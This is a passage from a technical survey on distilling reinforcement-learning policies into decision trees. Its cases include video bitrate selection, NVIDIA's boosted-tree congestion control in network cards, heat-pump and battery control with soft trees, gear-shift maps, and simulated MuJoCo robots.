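In the more surprising US results, Pensieve did badly and Metis's tree inherited the weakness, but Primo's tree beat Pensieve, its teacher, by 23%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the pruning and the imitation process. Heavy pruning may have removed the parts of Pensieve's policy that suited only the Norwegian connections. RobustMPC came within 1% of Primo's tree without any training, so much of the tree's advantage came from avoiding Pensieve's mistake.

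When a task already has labelled examples, Primo can fit a tree to them directly instead of copying a network. One of its cases is LinnOS, which predicts whether a solid-state drive will be slow to return data so that the computer can read from another drive instead. The original network has 8,706 parameters and took 33 microseconds per prediction on a busy machine, longer than the 25 microseconds the drive takes for a basic read.

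Primo's smaller tree for this task has seven leaves and uses three inputs. The average read took 303 microseconds with this tree, 746 with the network and 1,011 with no prediction. A slightly larger tree reduced the time to 267 microseconds. The network's slowness cancelled out part of its benefit, which makes this a much stronger case for a fast tree than Pensieve's 19 milliseconds.

### Pensieve with real viewers

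All the comparisons with Pensieve so far used recorded or simulated connections. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested Pensieve on Puffer, a free public website that streamed live television. They randomly assigned each session to one of five policies, without telling viewers which. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, totalling 13.1 years of video.

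| Policy | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Simple buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

The buffer rule, which had come last in Primo's simulations, delivered better picture quality than Pensieve. Pensieve stalled slightly less, but the margin of error on the stalling figures was 13% to 21%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Yan and colleagues concluded that Pensieve did not outperform the simple rule.

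The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve. Pensieve aimed for a high bitrate, while the other policies used a measure of picture quality for every version of each chunk. Its training recordings also differed from the connections of Puffer's viewers. Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on recordings from Puffer and ran another trial in early 2020. It did better than before but still significantly worse than the buffer rule. Yan and colleagues stress that Pensieve could still be useful on familiar networks with similar, pre-recorded videos.

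This matters more for a tree than the small losses from copying. If the 0.6% loss reported for Metis carried over to Puffer, the Metis tree would perform almost exactly like Pensieve, and an operator would still do better with the buffer rule, which is already fast and readable. An operator should therefore compare the teacher with a simple rule under live conditions before distilling the teacher.

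Live trials, however, such as those on Puffer, can't detect a difference as small as the 1% gained by restoring the missing bitrates. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years' worth of streamed video to reliably distinguish two policies whose performance differs by 15%. A simulator can detect smaller differences because it tests every policy on the same connections, but the policies may rank differently in real use.

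Learning did help on Puffer when it was limited to a smaller task. Fugu, the most successful policy overall, uses a neural network only to predict how long each version of a chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planning method then picks the bitrate. The network was trained on Puffer's own traffic, where each prediction can be checked as soon as the chunk arrives. A simpler model may not be good enough for this prediction. When Yan and colleagues replaced the network with a linear formula, viewers spent 2.5 times as much of their time waiting for stalled video.

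Researchers working on related systems have since looked for readable policies that don't require copying a network. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use language models and an evolutionary search to write and improve policy code, which they consider safer and easier to interpret than an opaque learned model. Xia, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Heuristics*, add learning to a simple rule for removing items from a cache. A language model can then explain why the system chose a particular configuration of the rule.

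## Congestion control inside a network card: ten small trees in place of one

A policy that controls congestion from inside a network card has only about 2 microseconds to make each decision, and AuTO's tree for long flows took about 9 on a programmable card. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) describes how NVIDIA trained a neural network for this job, found it too slow for the card and replaced it with an ensemble of up to ten small trees. The trees then made the live decisions on a 64-server test cluster.

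### Sending rates from delays

Servers in a modern data centre can read and write each other's memory through their network cards, without involving the main processors. The card therefore has to set each flow's sending rate. If the flows together send more than a switch can forward, packets wait in the switch's queue, and when the queue is full the switch drops any more that arrive. If they send too little, some of the link's capacity goes unused.

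NVIDIA's policy, RL-CC, runs as a separate copy for each flow and knows nothing about the other flows. It sends a probe packet, measures the round-trip time, and multiplies the flow's sending rate by a number such as 0.9 or 1.1. With the settings used on the cluster, the reward is:

reward = −(0.064 − max(inflation − 1.5, 0) × √rate)²

Inflation is the round-trip time divided by its value on an empty network. This formula leads to fair sharing. Suppose 64 flows share a link equally and the rate is expressed as a share of the link's full speed, so √rate is 1/8 for each. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 at an inflation of 2.012, because 0.512 ÷ 8 = 0.064. A flow that sends at four times its fair share has the same inflation because it waits in the same queue, but its product is 0.128, so it should slow down. A flow at a quarter of its fair share has a product of 0.032 and should speed up.

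The formula also predicts how delay grows with the number of flows. It gives an inflation of 2.0 with 64 flows, 2.9 with 512 and 4.4 with 2,048. The simulated delays were nearly in proportion, at 12, 18 and 28 microseconds.

The teacher is a policy-gradient network whose only output is the multiplier. Because the reward has a known formula, the training method can calculate directly whether a flow was sending too fast or too slowly, and adjust the network's output in that state. It needs no Q-values, so VIPER's weights weren't available for training the trees. Fuhrer and colleagues instead recorded several runs of the trained network and fitted the trees to its outputs by least squares.

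The same one-off copying made karts fall off their track in the DAgger experiments, but Fuhrer and colleagues report no such drift. One likely reason is that congestion control corrects itself. A flow that sends slightly too fast soon measures a longer delay, and the neural network's runs contain plenty of long delays, so the trees' mistakes seldom lead to situations that those runs don't cover.

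### From 450 microseconds to 0.9

The ConnectX-6 Dx card used in the study has small processors next to its data path that can run a congestion-control program. These processors have no floating-point arithmetic, no library of mathematical functions, and only a few hundred bytes of memory for the policy. A round trip takes about 10 microseconds, so Fuhrer and colleagues allowed about 2 microseconds between receiving a probe's reply and changing the rate. The hand-written rules DCQCN and Swift both meet this limit.

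The original network had 2,753 weights and a recurrent memory of 32 numbers per flow. Even at one byte per weight, it wouldn't have fitted on the card.

The engineers first tried to keep the network and make it faster. They quantised it, replacing its fractional weights with integers, and used lookup tables for the functions that the processors couldn't compute. They also trained smaller versions, but each decision still took about 450 microseconds. They then replaced the network's recurrent memory with a sliding window of recent history as input, which let them shrink the network to one hidden layer and cut the time to 17 microseconds. They couldn't shrink it further without harming its performance, so they turned to trees.

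| Policy | Arithmetic operations | Decision latency (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised recurrent network | 2,600 | 450 |
| Small network with a sliding window | 200 | 17 |
| Boosted trees | at most 150 | 0.9 |

The paper reports a 500-fold speedup, which compares the trees with the recurrent network (450 ÷ 0.9). The small network was a better alternative, and the trees are about 19 times faster than it (17 ÷ 0.9). The other factor of 26 came from removing the recurrent memory, which an engineer could have done without using trees. The trees also required removing it, since an ordinary tree has no memory.

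The number of operations doesn't explain the remaining factor of 19. The small network takes about 85 nanoseconds per operation, and the trees take about 6. Ten full trees of depth four contain 150 tests, but a single decision passes through at most 40 of them, so the trees' true operation count may be lower. More importantly, a tree needs only comparisons and additions, while a network needs multiplications, rescaling and table lookups.

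Khalilov, Schneider and colleagues (2026) show in *PCM* how slow arithmetic can be on such hardware. They ran Swift, a hand-written rule that uses divisions and a square root, on the newer ConnectX-8, which also lacks floating-point hardware. With a standard software square root, each hardware thread took about 9.5 microseconds per decision. A faster square-root routine cut this to 1.9 microseconds, and rewriting the formulas to use only multiplications cut it to about 1.1.

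The trees are about as fast as a carefully optimised hand-written rule, although the two ran on different cards. The small network's 17 microseconds may be due as much to its code as to the use of a neural network, because a speedup as large as Swift's would have cut the time to about 2 microseconds. That speedup may not have been possible, since NVIDIA's engineers had already converted the network to integers and lookup tables.

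Limited precision is another risk of doing arithmetic on a network card. In a simulation by Khalilov and colleagues, Swift's rates became erratic when it used the card's 32-bit number format, and the transfers took 8.76 milliseconds instead of 2.17. A 64-bit format fixed this. Trees are less prone to the problem because they don't multiply rounded numbers.

### Why one tree wasn't enough

Metis had already shown that a single tree could replace a networking policy, so Fuhrer and colleagues tried that first. A tree small enough to fit in the card's memory didn't perform well. They give no figures and don't analyse why, but the nature of the task could plausibly explain it.

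Pensieve's tree chose among six bitrates, but RL-CC outputs a multiplier for the sending rate, which can take any value. A regression tree has one value per leaf, so a tree of depth four can produce at most 16 different multipliers. Small errors compound because the rate is multiplied again at every decision. A tree that outputs 1.02 when a flow should hold its rate would double that rate in 35 decisions if nothing intervened. In practice, rising delay makes the policy cut the rate, so with a coarse tree the rate would probably swing around the right value instead of settling.

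Gradient boosting builds trees one at a time, each correcting the error left by the earlier ones, and it uses the same memory more efficiently. Fuhrer and colleagues used CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and limited it to ten trees of depth four.

Suppose the right multiplier is the sum of two effects, one for the current delay and one for the previous delay, and each effect has 16 levels. A single tree needs a leaf for every combination, 256 in all. Two trees that store one effect each need only 32. Ten trees of depth four have at most 160 leaves, but the sums of their outputs can take far more than 160 values. The advantage shrinks if the effects interact strongly, because every combination then needs its own value.

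### The same accuracy, a different speed

Two experiments separate the performance lost in copying the policy into trees from the performance gained by running faster. The first simulated both policies with the same decision latency of 2 microseconds. The second ran them at their real speeds on a cluster of seven cards. Both measured goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, as a share of the link's capacity.

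| Test | Flows | Small network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, equal latency | 64 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Simulation, equal latency | 512 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Simulation, equal latency | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Real cards | 16 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Real cards | 64 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Real cards | 128 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

In the simulation, the delays also matched to within about 1%, so copying the network into trees barely changed performance. On real cards, the network did slightly better than the trees with 16 flows but far worse with 64, where each flow lost an average of 60,000 packets under the network and 1.6 under the trees. The trees' 5-point deficit at 16 flows has no obvious cause. It doesn't appear in the simulation, so it may come from details of the real cards that the simulator leaves out.

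The recurrent network took 450 microseconds and had goodput of 0.91, 0.33 and 0.40 on real cards, almost the same as the network that took 17 microseconds. That 26-fold speed-up barely changed goodput, but a further 19-fold speed-up made the policy work. An engineer in this position should care whether a policy meets the deadline, not how much faster it is.

That deadline depends on the policy and the traffic. In their own simulation of eight senders, Khalilov and colleagues made Swift wait longer between decisions. The flows still shared the link fairly when Swift reacted only every 36 microseconds. At 291 microseconds the shares became noticeably unequal, and the last transfer finished 11% later. RL-CC's small network also worked at 17 microseconds when there were few flows. It may have had trouble with more flows partly because of its training, since a policy that has learned to make large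 changes every couple of microseconds will overshoot when its decisions arrive late. The study doesn't report training a network with the 17-microsecond delay built into the simulator. Doing so might have produced a network that made smaller changes and worked on the card.

### Against DCQCN and Swift

Fuhrer and colleagues then compared the trees with two hand-written rules, DCQCN and Swift, on 64 servers connected by two levels of switches. DCQCN slows a flow when switches mark its packets to signal growing congestion. Swift, like RL-CC, relies on delay, but it raises the rate by adding to it rather than multiplying it.

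When many servers sent to one, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput than the trees but much longer delays. When every server sent to every other, the trees had higher goodput and shorter delays than DCQCN at every scale tested. The differences in packet loss were large:

| Traffic | Flows | DCQCN | Swift | RL-CC trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many to one | 128 | 886.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Many to one | 4,096 | 25.7 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
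| All to all | 64 | 225.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All to all | 2,048 | 26.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

*Average packets lost per flow.*

A third test timed a standard operation in which all processes exchange messages and wait for each other. The trees were fastest at every message size except 32 bytes, where they cut the sending rate too readily. In a fourth test, on the seven-card cluster, bursts of short flows interrupted a few long ones. The trees made room for the short flows fastest and recovered fastest afterwards. The researchers themselves judged that DCQCN and Swift each failed two of the four tests and that RL-CC passed them all.

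The copy worked on a real network with two levels of switches, which is encouraging because NVIDIA had trained the neural network in a simulation with a single switch. The comparison with Swift is less reliable. Swift comes from another company and had no official implementation, so Fuhrer and colleagues wrote their own, and a better one might have passed more of the tests. They left out HPCC, a rule that reacts quickly to changing traffic, because their switches couldn't provide the measurements it needs. All the traffic was synthetic, and no test lasted more than a minute.

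Independent evidence supports the complaint that one set of hand-tuned parameters rarely suits every kind of traffic. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an AI cluster whose operators switched DCQCN off because they couldn't find settings that worked for both training and storage traffic. They tuned the rest of the network to run without congestion control, rather than replacing DCQCN with a learned policy.

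### Nine numbers instead of 150 tests

Fuhrer and colleagues chose trees for speed, and when they wanted to explain the policy they didn't read the trees. They fed RL-CC nine combinations of artificial past and present conditions and noted the multiplier each time:

| Previous condition | Now under-used | Now on target | Now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-used | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
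| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

The columns show that the policy speeds up when the link is under-used and slows down when it is congested, as expected. The rows show that RL-CC cuts the rate by 10% or 11% when congestion has just begun, but by only 6% when congestion continues. Fuhrer and colleagues suggest that it has learned to wait for its earlier cut, and those of the other flows, to take effect. DCQCN instead cuts harder the longer congestion lasts. RL-CC also slows down by 8% when an under-used link reaches its target, apparently because it anticipates that other flows will speed up.

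This explanation is useful, and someone who designs congestion-control rules by hand could borrow from it. But testing the neural network on the same nine inputs would have worked just as well, so the trees contributed nothing to the explanation. The table also covers only nine points, which the researchers labeled themselves, and the policy could still respond oddly to inputs between them.

The nine numbers fit the explanation for why boosting worked. Adding one effect for the current condition to one for the previous condition reproduces all of them to within 0.03. An additive policy like this takes little memory to store as a sum of trees. A nine-entry table with some smoothing between the entries might also control congestion well enough by itself, but nobody in the study tested this.

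To explain one of the ensemble's decisions, a person has to follow ten paths of four tests each and add up ten numbers, none of which means much alone. For example, a 10% cut might be the sum of a large cut from the first tree and several small corrections in both directions.

Software can check whether some of the inputs settle the decision, for example whether the current delay guarantees a cut regardless of the earlier delays. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this check is fast for a single tree, but that no generally fast method exists for ensembles if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. It also shows that the difficulty remains when the individual trees are made smaller, but not when the number of trees is limited.

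RL-CC's ensemble is small enough for that result to be encouraging, although "efficient" in this theory describes how the amount of computation grows, not the actual running time. Choosing one leaf from each of the ten trees gives up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, combinations. Most of these combine leaves whose conditions contradict each other, and a good program would skip them. Bassan and colleagues distinguish this computational interpretability from whether a person can understand the model, which their theorems don't address.

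### What has reached network cards since

Merritt's *The Data Center's Traffic Cop*, an NVIDIA blog post written before the trees were finished, announced that RL-CC was "coming soon to a data center near you". According to the post, the RL-CC research team was working with NVIDIA's hardware engineers to optimise neural networks for future devices, and was separately turning the policy into boosted trees that operators could adopt immediately.

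NVIDIA's public documentation shows no sign that the distilled policy has become a standard product. As of September 2026, NVIDIA's *Congestion Control Infrastructure* lists two built-in algorithms for its cards, DCQCN and ZTR-RTT. ZTR-RTT adds precise delay measurements to DCQCN's approach. The documentation doesn't describe either as learned. Customers can run their own algorithms instead, so some may use a learned policy privately.

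Outsiders can reproduce only part of the 2022 work. NVlabs' *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* provides the training code and simulator. But according to an NVIDIA employee in the developer forum thread *Connect X6-DX Programmable congestion control*, the public programming kit supports BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8 onwards, not the ConnectX-6 Dx card that ran the trees.

The newer cards relax some of the limits that ruled out the neural network in 2022. ConnectX-8 has 256 hardware threads for this kind of program, and the standard configuration uses 48 of them. The extra threads let the card serve more flows at once but don't shorten any single decision. The programming kit reserves only 48 bytes per flow, so Khalilov and colleagues kept the rest of each flow's data in a shared pool, where their version of Swift uses 208 bytes per flow. They implemented eleven policies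 for congestion control and routing, all hand-written.

They mainly wanted to let operators write a policy once, in ordinary C code, and run it on different companies' cards. The industry is moving the same way. *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the Ultra Ethernet standard adds programmable congestion management. This should make a policy like RL-CC easier to deploy, because ten trees are just if-else statements. Engineers can also now train boosted trees directly by reinforcement learning, which would remove the copying step.

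A neural network can still run on network hardware if the task allows more time or the operator buys more hardware. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) presents a large pretrained network that classifies traffic on a programmable card. It is up to 328 times faster than earlier models of its kind, but it takes 2.3 milliseconds, over a thousand times RL-CC's limit. Small models can run in microseconds on cards with reconfigurable chips (FPGAs), but *Real-Time In-Network Machine Learning on P4-Programmable FPGA SmartNICs with Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2025) reports some loss of accuracy, with a normalised squared error of up to 0.15 with 8 fractional bits. *FENIX* (2025) attaches an FPGA to a switch and runs quantised networks there. Extra hardware costs money, and the operators of the Fire-Flyer cluster cite cost and complexity as drawbacks even of ordinary programmable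 cards.

Researchers increasingly use language models to write new congestion-control rules. *Utility Function is All You Need* (2026) uses them to write and gradually improve the C++ function that scores a flow's performance. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) puts the hardware's limits in the prompt, with instructions to avoid floating-point arithmetic and unbounded loops. The model sometimes fails to follow these instructions, so the code still needs checking, but there is no neural network to distill afterwards.

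The results can be far easier to read than ten boosted trees. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) gives a four-case rule, effectively a small decision tree, based on a language model's behaviour. The rule cuts the amount of data in transit by a quarter or a half after packet loss and by 10% when delay rises, adds a little when conditions are stable, and otherwise changes nothing. However, it waits two seconds after each change, which is about 200,000 round trips on the network that RL-CC was built for.

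## Heat pumps and vehicle powertrains: trees for engineers

NVIDIA's engineers needed trees that could react within a microsecond or two, and they never had to read them. A heat pump or an automatic gearbox allows far more time for each decision, but an engineer has to answer for what the machine does. Two 2025 studies copied networks into trees with such engineers in mind, one on heat pumps by Ghent University and Daikin Europe, and one on gear shifting by Fraunhofer Austria, Bosch Engineering and partners. Both let the copied policy make the decisions itself, but only in simulation.

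### Soft trees

The heat-pump study extends a method that Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill2Explain*, used to copy a DQN that controls a home battery. Instead of CART, they used a soft (or differentiable) decision tree, which learns by gradient descent, as neural networks do. An ordinary test sends each state either left or right. A soft test sends it both ways, in shares that depend on how far the state is from the threshold:

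share sent left = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(w·x + b)))

Here, x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b sets the threshold, and α controls how sharp the test is. Suppose a test with α = 1 compares a server's memory use with 80%. At 82%, one branch gets 88% of the state and the other 12%. At 90%, practically everything goes to one branch. The tree's output is the average of its leaves, weighted by these shares, so a small change in a threshold changes the output only slightly. After training, each test keeps only its most heavily weighted input and sends each state down a single branch. This produces an ordinary decision tree but can change some of its decisions.

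The leaves store a probability for each action, so Gokhale and colleagues convert the DQN's Q-values with the softmax formula:

probability of action a = e^(Q(s, a) ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of e^(Q(s, b) ÷ τ) over all actions b)

For the leaking server, restarting is worth 8.26 and waiting 7.81. With the temperature τ set to 1, restarting gets a probability of 61%. With τ = 0.03, the value that Gokhale and colleagues chose, it gets almost 100%, while two actions whose values differ by only 0.01 get 58% and 42%. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tree's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

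divergence = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all actions

Fitting the tree to softmax probabilities instead of raw Q-values helps because a regression tree can estimate Q-values accurately and still pick the wrong actions. Adding 10 to every Q-value in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the tree doesn't use splits to predict how good the state is. However, at such a low softmax temperature, a gap of 0.2 between two actions' Q-values gives almost the same probabilities as a gap of 50. Unlike VIPER, the method therefore doesn't focus on the mistakes that lose the most reward.

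A policy-gradient teacher already outputs probabilities, so the leaves can learn them directly. With either kind of teacher, a leaf's best prediction is the teacher's average probabilities over the states that reach it.

On the battery, trees of depth 2 and 3 performed about 5% worse than the DQN on average, and 20% to 25% better than a rule that tries to use as much of the home's own solar power as possible. But training was unreliable. With a simple day-and-night electricity price, three of the five trees at each depth did well and the other two noticeably worse. Training adjusts all the tests in a soft tree at once, so a small change near the top alters which states reach every test below it.

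### Growing one branch at a time

Full soft trees also waste tests where the teacher's decisions are simple. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* tackles both problems by growing the tree one test at a time:

1. The program trains a single soft test and its two leaves on all the data.
2. It sends each example down the branch that the test selects.
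3. It measures the divergence between each leaf and the teacher.
4. It replaces the worst leaf with a new test, trained only on the examples that reach that leaf.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the tree has the permitted number of tests.

Suppose the teacher always switches the heat pump off on mild afternoons but chooses between several power levels on cold mornings. The afternoon leaf matches the teacher immediately and stays a leaf, which leaves the remaining tests for the mornings. A full tree with seven tests has three levels everywhere, while an asymmetric one can be up to seven levels deep in one place. The program fixes the upper tests once it has trained them, which removes the main source of instability. However, as with CART, it can't revise a poor first split.

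The teacher was a DQN with four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. It chose among five power levels in BOPTEST, a standard set of simulated buildings, and its reward was:

reward = −(added discomfort + 100 × electricity cost)

The researchers trained the DQN and the trees on two months of data and evaluated them on another 14 days. The trees had from 3 to 31 tests. With enough tests, the asymmetric trees came closer to the DQN's average daily reward than full trees of the same size, and they needed fewer tests to get close.

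The study reports only this combined reward, not separate figures for cost and comfort, so an engineer can't tell whether a tree saves money by letting the house get colder. It also doesn't compare the trees with a thermostat or other simple rule, or with CART. The missing CART comparison is more serious because CART trees are already lopsided and their upper splits also stay fixed. The asymmetric method clearly improves on full soft trees, but it may mostly fix weaknesses that CART never had.

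### A building with 21 inputs

A small tree can copy a policy more easily when there are only four inputs. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 21 inputs, including weather and forecasts, to control a battery in an office building with solar panels. On the test data, their best policy-gradient network earned €568 more than the existing controller, while a depth-5 tree copied from it earned only €29 more than the controller. The researchers used the tree to explain the policy and concluded that it couldn't replace the network.

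Butt and colleagues attribute the loss to the network's more complex use of forecasts, but the tree also splits on a price forecast. The copying procedure is a more likely cause. The network could set any battery current from −60 to 60 amperes, while the tree could only choose between charging, discharging and doing nothing. The researchers also fitted a tree to the existing controller's decisions, and that tree earned €1,420 less than the controller. Because the procedure copied even the old controller so badly, its results are weak evidence of how well a tree could imitate the network. The tree is also doubtful as an explanation of the network, because it earns 5% of the network's profit and so misses most of what makes the network profitable.

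### From a network to a gear-shift table

Car engineers already have a readable format for control logic, the look-up table, which they call a map. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve the map that selects gears in an automatic transmission. Their policy chooses a gear every half second based on the car's speed, the engine's speed and the accelerator pedal's position. The reward penalises fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed.

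The researchers first tried to learn a table directly with Q-learning. The learned table never beat the existing map, according to *Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a set of slides on the project. Q-learning had to learn each entry from separate trials, and someone had to choose the table's divisions in advance. The researchers therefore trained neural networks with a policy-gradient method, copied them into trees with CART, and used the trees' thresholds as the divisions.

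They recorded the network's choice of gear at 100 values of each of three inputs, a million combinations. This covers any state the tree might reach, so they didn't need DAgger. The method works only for a few inputs, since six would require a trillion combinations. It also gives situations that a car never encounters as much weight as everyday driving.

The table shows the results for one network and the tree distilled from it on the standard driving cycle used for training. A speed fault occurs when the car is outside the permitted speed range for more than a second, and a test allows at most ten faults.

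| Policy | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing map | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept only 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy. That figure slightly understates the tree's performance, because the tree followed the prescribed speed better and a policy can save fuel by falling behind. But the example is also favourable, because Laflamme and colleagues trained 34 networks and picked this tree as the smallest that beat the existing map. Trees matched their networks consistently only from a depth of about 9. On driving cycles that the networks hadn't trained on, trees of depth 3 generally used more fuel and varied more, while those of depth 6 did about as well as the networks.

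### Seven rules and an odd gear

The researchers turned the depth-3 tree into a table with 30 entries, but its whole policy fits into seven rules (speeds rounded):

| Car's speed | Accelerator pedal | Engine speed | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 km/h | Any | Up to 2,091 rpm | 2 |
| 20 to 40 km/h | Any | Up to 2,091 rpm | 6 |
| Up to 40 km/h | Any | Above 2,091 rpm | 3 |
| Above 40 km/h | Up to half | Up to 3,667 rpm | 8 |
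| Above 40 km/h | Up to half | Above 3,667 rpm | 5 |
| Above 40 km/h | Over half | Up to 3,485 rpm | 6 |
| Above 40 km/h | Over half | Above 3,485 rpm | 4 |

Gear 5 looks wrong because shifting down when the driver is pressing the pedal lightly and the engine is already turning fast makes the engine turn faster still. In the test, the tree did this at a point where both the network and the existing map stayed in gear 8, so the copying introduced the fault. Laflamme and colleagues point out that an engineer could spot the entry, change it to 8 and check whether the policy improves, but they don't report trying it.

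The rules also reveal a problem that editing one entry won't fix. With a light pedal and the engine above 2,091 rpm, the gearbox jumps from gear 3 straight to gear 8 at about 40 km/h. Nothing in the reward discourages this, and both the network and the tree changed gear much more often than the existing map. Laflamme and colleagues suggest adding comfort to the reward or limiting how often the policy may shift, but either would require retraining.

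Converting the tree into a table makes it longer because the table needs an entry for every combination of input ranges. Two thresholds for the car's speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal give 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The third engine threshold, at 3,545 rpm, never changes the gear, so deleting it would leave 24 entries. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 tests, and if they are spread evenly over the three inputs, the table has 22³ = 10,648 entries. At depth 9, where the trees become reliable, the table could be as large as the million-point grid that the researchers started from, although the tree has at most 512 leaves. An engineer who needs that performance would do better to run the tree as if-else code.

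### Writing the policy into an existing map

Laflamme and colleagues wanted a table partly because ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle software, makes no provision for machine learning, and they treat neural networks as ruled out. That is less clear now, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers safety-related AI in series-production vehicles. The document doesn't make any given network easy to approve, though, and a table can still go through the established process.

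More recent work does without a decision tree. In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the map that sets how much air a diesel engine should take in. They kept the map and trained a network to add a small correction to its output. They then calculated the correction at each of the map's entries and added it permanently, so the network was no longer needed.

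This loses a little performance, because the map can't store corrections that vary between its entries. But the map keeps its size and divisions, so engineers can compare the old and new versions entry by entry. The researchers tested the method on a production engine controller connected to a simulated engine. Starting from a deliberately poor map, the method arrived at one close to the manufacturer's own. The test suggests that the method can recover a good map, but doesn't show that it can improve on one.

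### Whether the hardware needed a tree

Neither of the two 2025 studies reports decision times, and speed was probably only a minor reason to use a tree in either. For home energy, Gokhale and colleagues give limited hardware as a second reason. Their DQN has 4,800 parameters and their trees have 10 or 22, which they describe as about 200 times smaller. The stored files shrink much less, from 22 kilobytes to 4 or 7. The battery needs only one decision an hour, so almost any controller that can hold the network has time to run it.

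Hardware is more of an obstacle in cars. *Methodology for Real-World Automated Function Development* (Badalian, Picerno and colleagues, 2025) describes taking learned control functions from simulation to a real vehicle, and lists real-time limits, safety and fitting into existing software tools among the barriers. Kampmeier and colleagues ran their network on a small separate computer because manufacturers rarely give outsiders full access to the engine controller. A finished map avoids both difficulties, since the controller already has the software to read it.

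A heating system can work without local computing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) let a neural network control the heating of an occupied house in Madrid for almost two weeks. The network ran in the cloud, made a decision every 30 minutes and mostly kept the rooms within the residents' chosen limits, although the trial had no conventional controller for comparison. In simulation, deciding every five minutes had brought no substantial benefit, and on a real heat pump it could wear out the compressor. The weak point was the Wi-Fi link to the relays that operate the floor valves. When a relay lost its connection, its valve could miss a decision and not receive another for half an hour. A tree on a local controller would have had the same problem unless the controller was wired to the valves.

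A readable policy might have helped more. Manjavacas and colleagues name the network's opacity as a primary drawback, and their analysis of the trained policy ranked humidity among its most important inputs. Their simulator got humidity wrong because it left out the steam that escapes when residents shower with the bathroom door open. A tree would show the humidity level at which the policy changes the heating, and an engineer could compare that level with readings from the house before switching the system on.

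## Simulated robots: where trees lose most, and trees trained without a teacher

The gear-shift policy had three inputs and chose one gear at a time. A simulated robot can have 17 inputs and six motors, and its policy must set the torque of every motor at every step. Many of these robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard test of learned control. A tree distilled from one of these robots' policies can earn only half the teacher's return. This is one reason some researchers train the tree directly by reinforcement learning instead.

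### Ten networks and their copies

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic copied ten trained networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. The teacher for the car in the valley with a fixed list of actions was a DQN, and the other nine were trained with policy-gradient and actor-critic methods. The figures after ± show how much the returns varied.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
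|---|---|---|
| Car in the valley | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Car in the valley, continuous force | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Balancing a pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer (MuJoCo) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
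| Walker2d (MuJoCo) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two robots that run or walk on two legs, achieved 56% and 46% of their teachers' returns. Walker2d earns a point for every step it stays upright and more for moving forward, so the wide spread in its returns suggests that it often fell early. Its average return is above 1,500, the threshold Ringer and Tokic chose for steady walking, but many runs must have scored well below that.

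In LunarLander, where the task is to land a small spacecraft, the tree scored 84 points higher than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network overfitted and that the simpler tree generalises better. Another possibility is that, in the test, the network sampled its actions from its output probabilities, while the tree always took the most likely action.

### Too many joints for too few leaves

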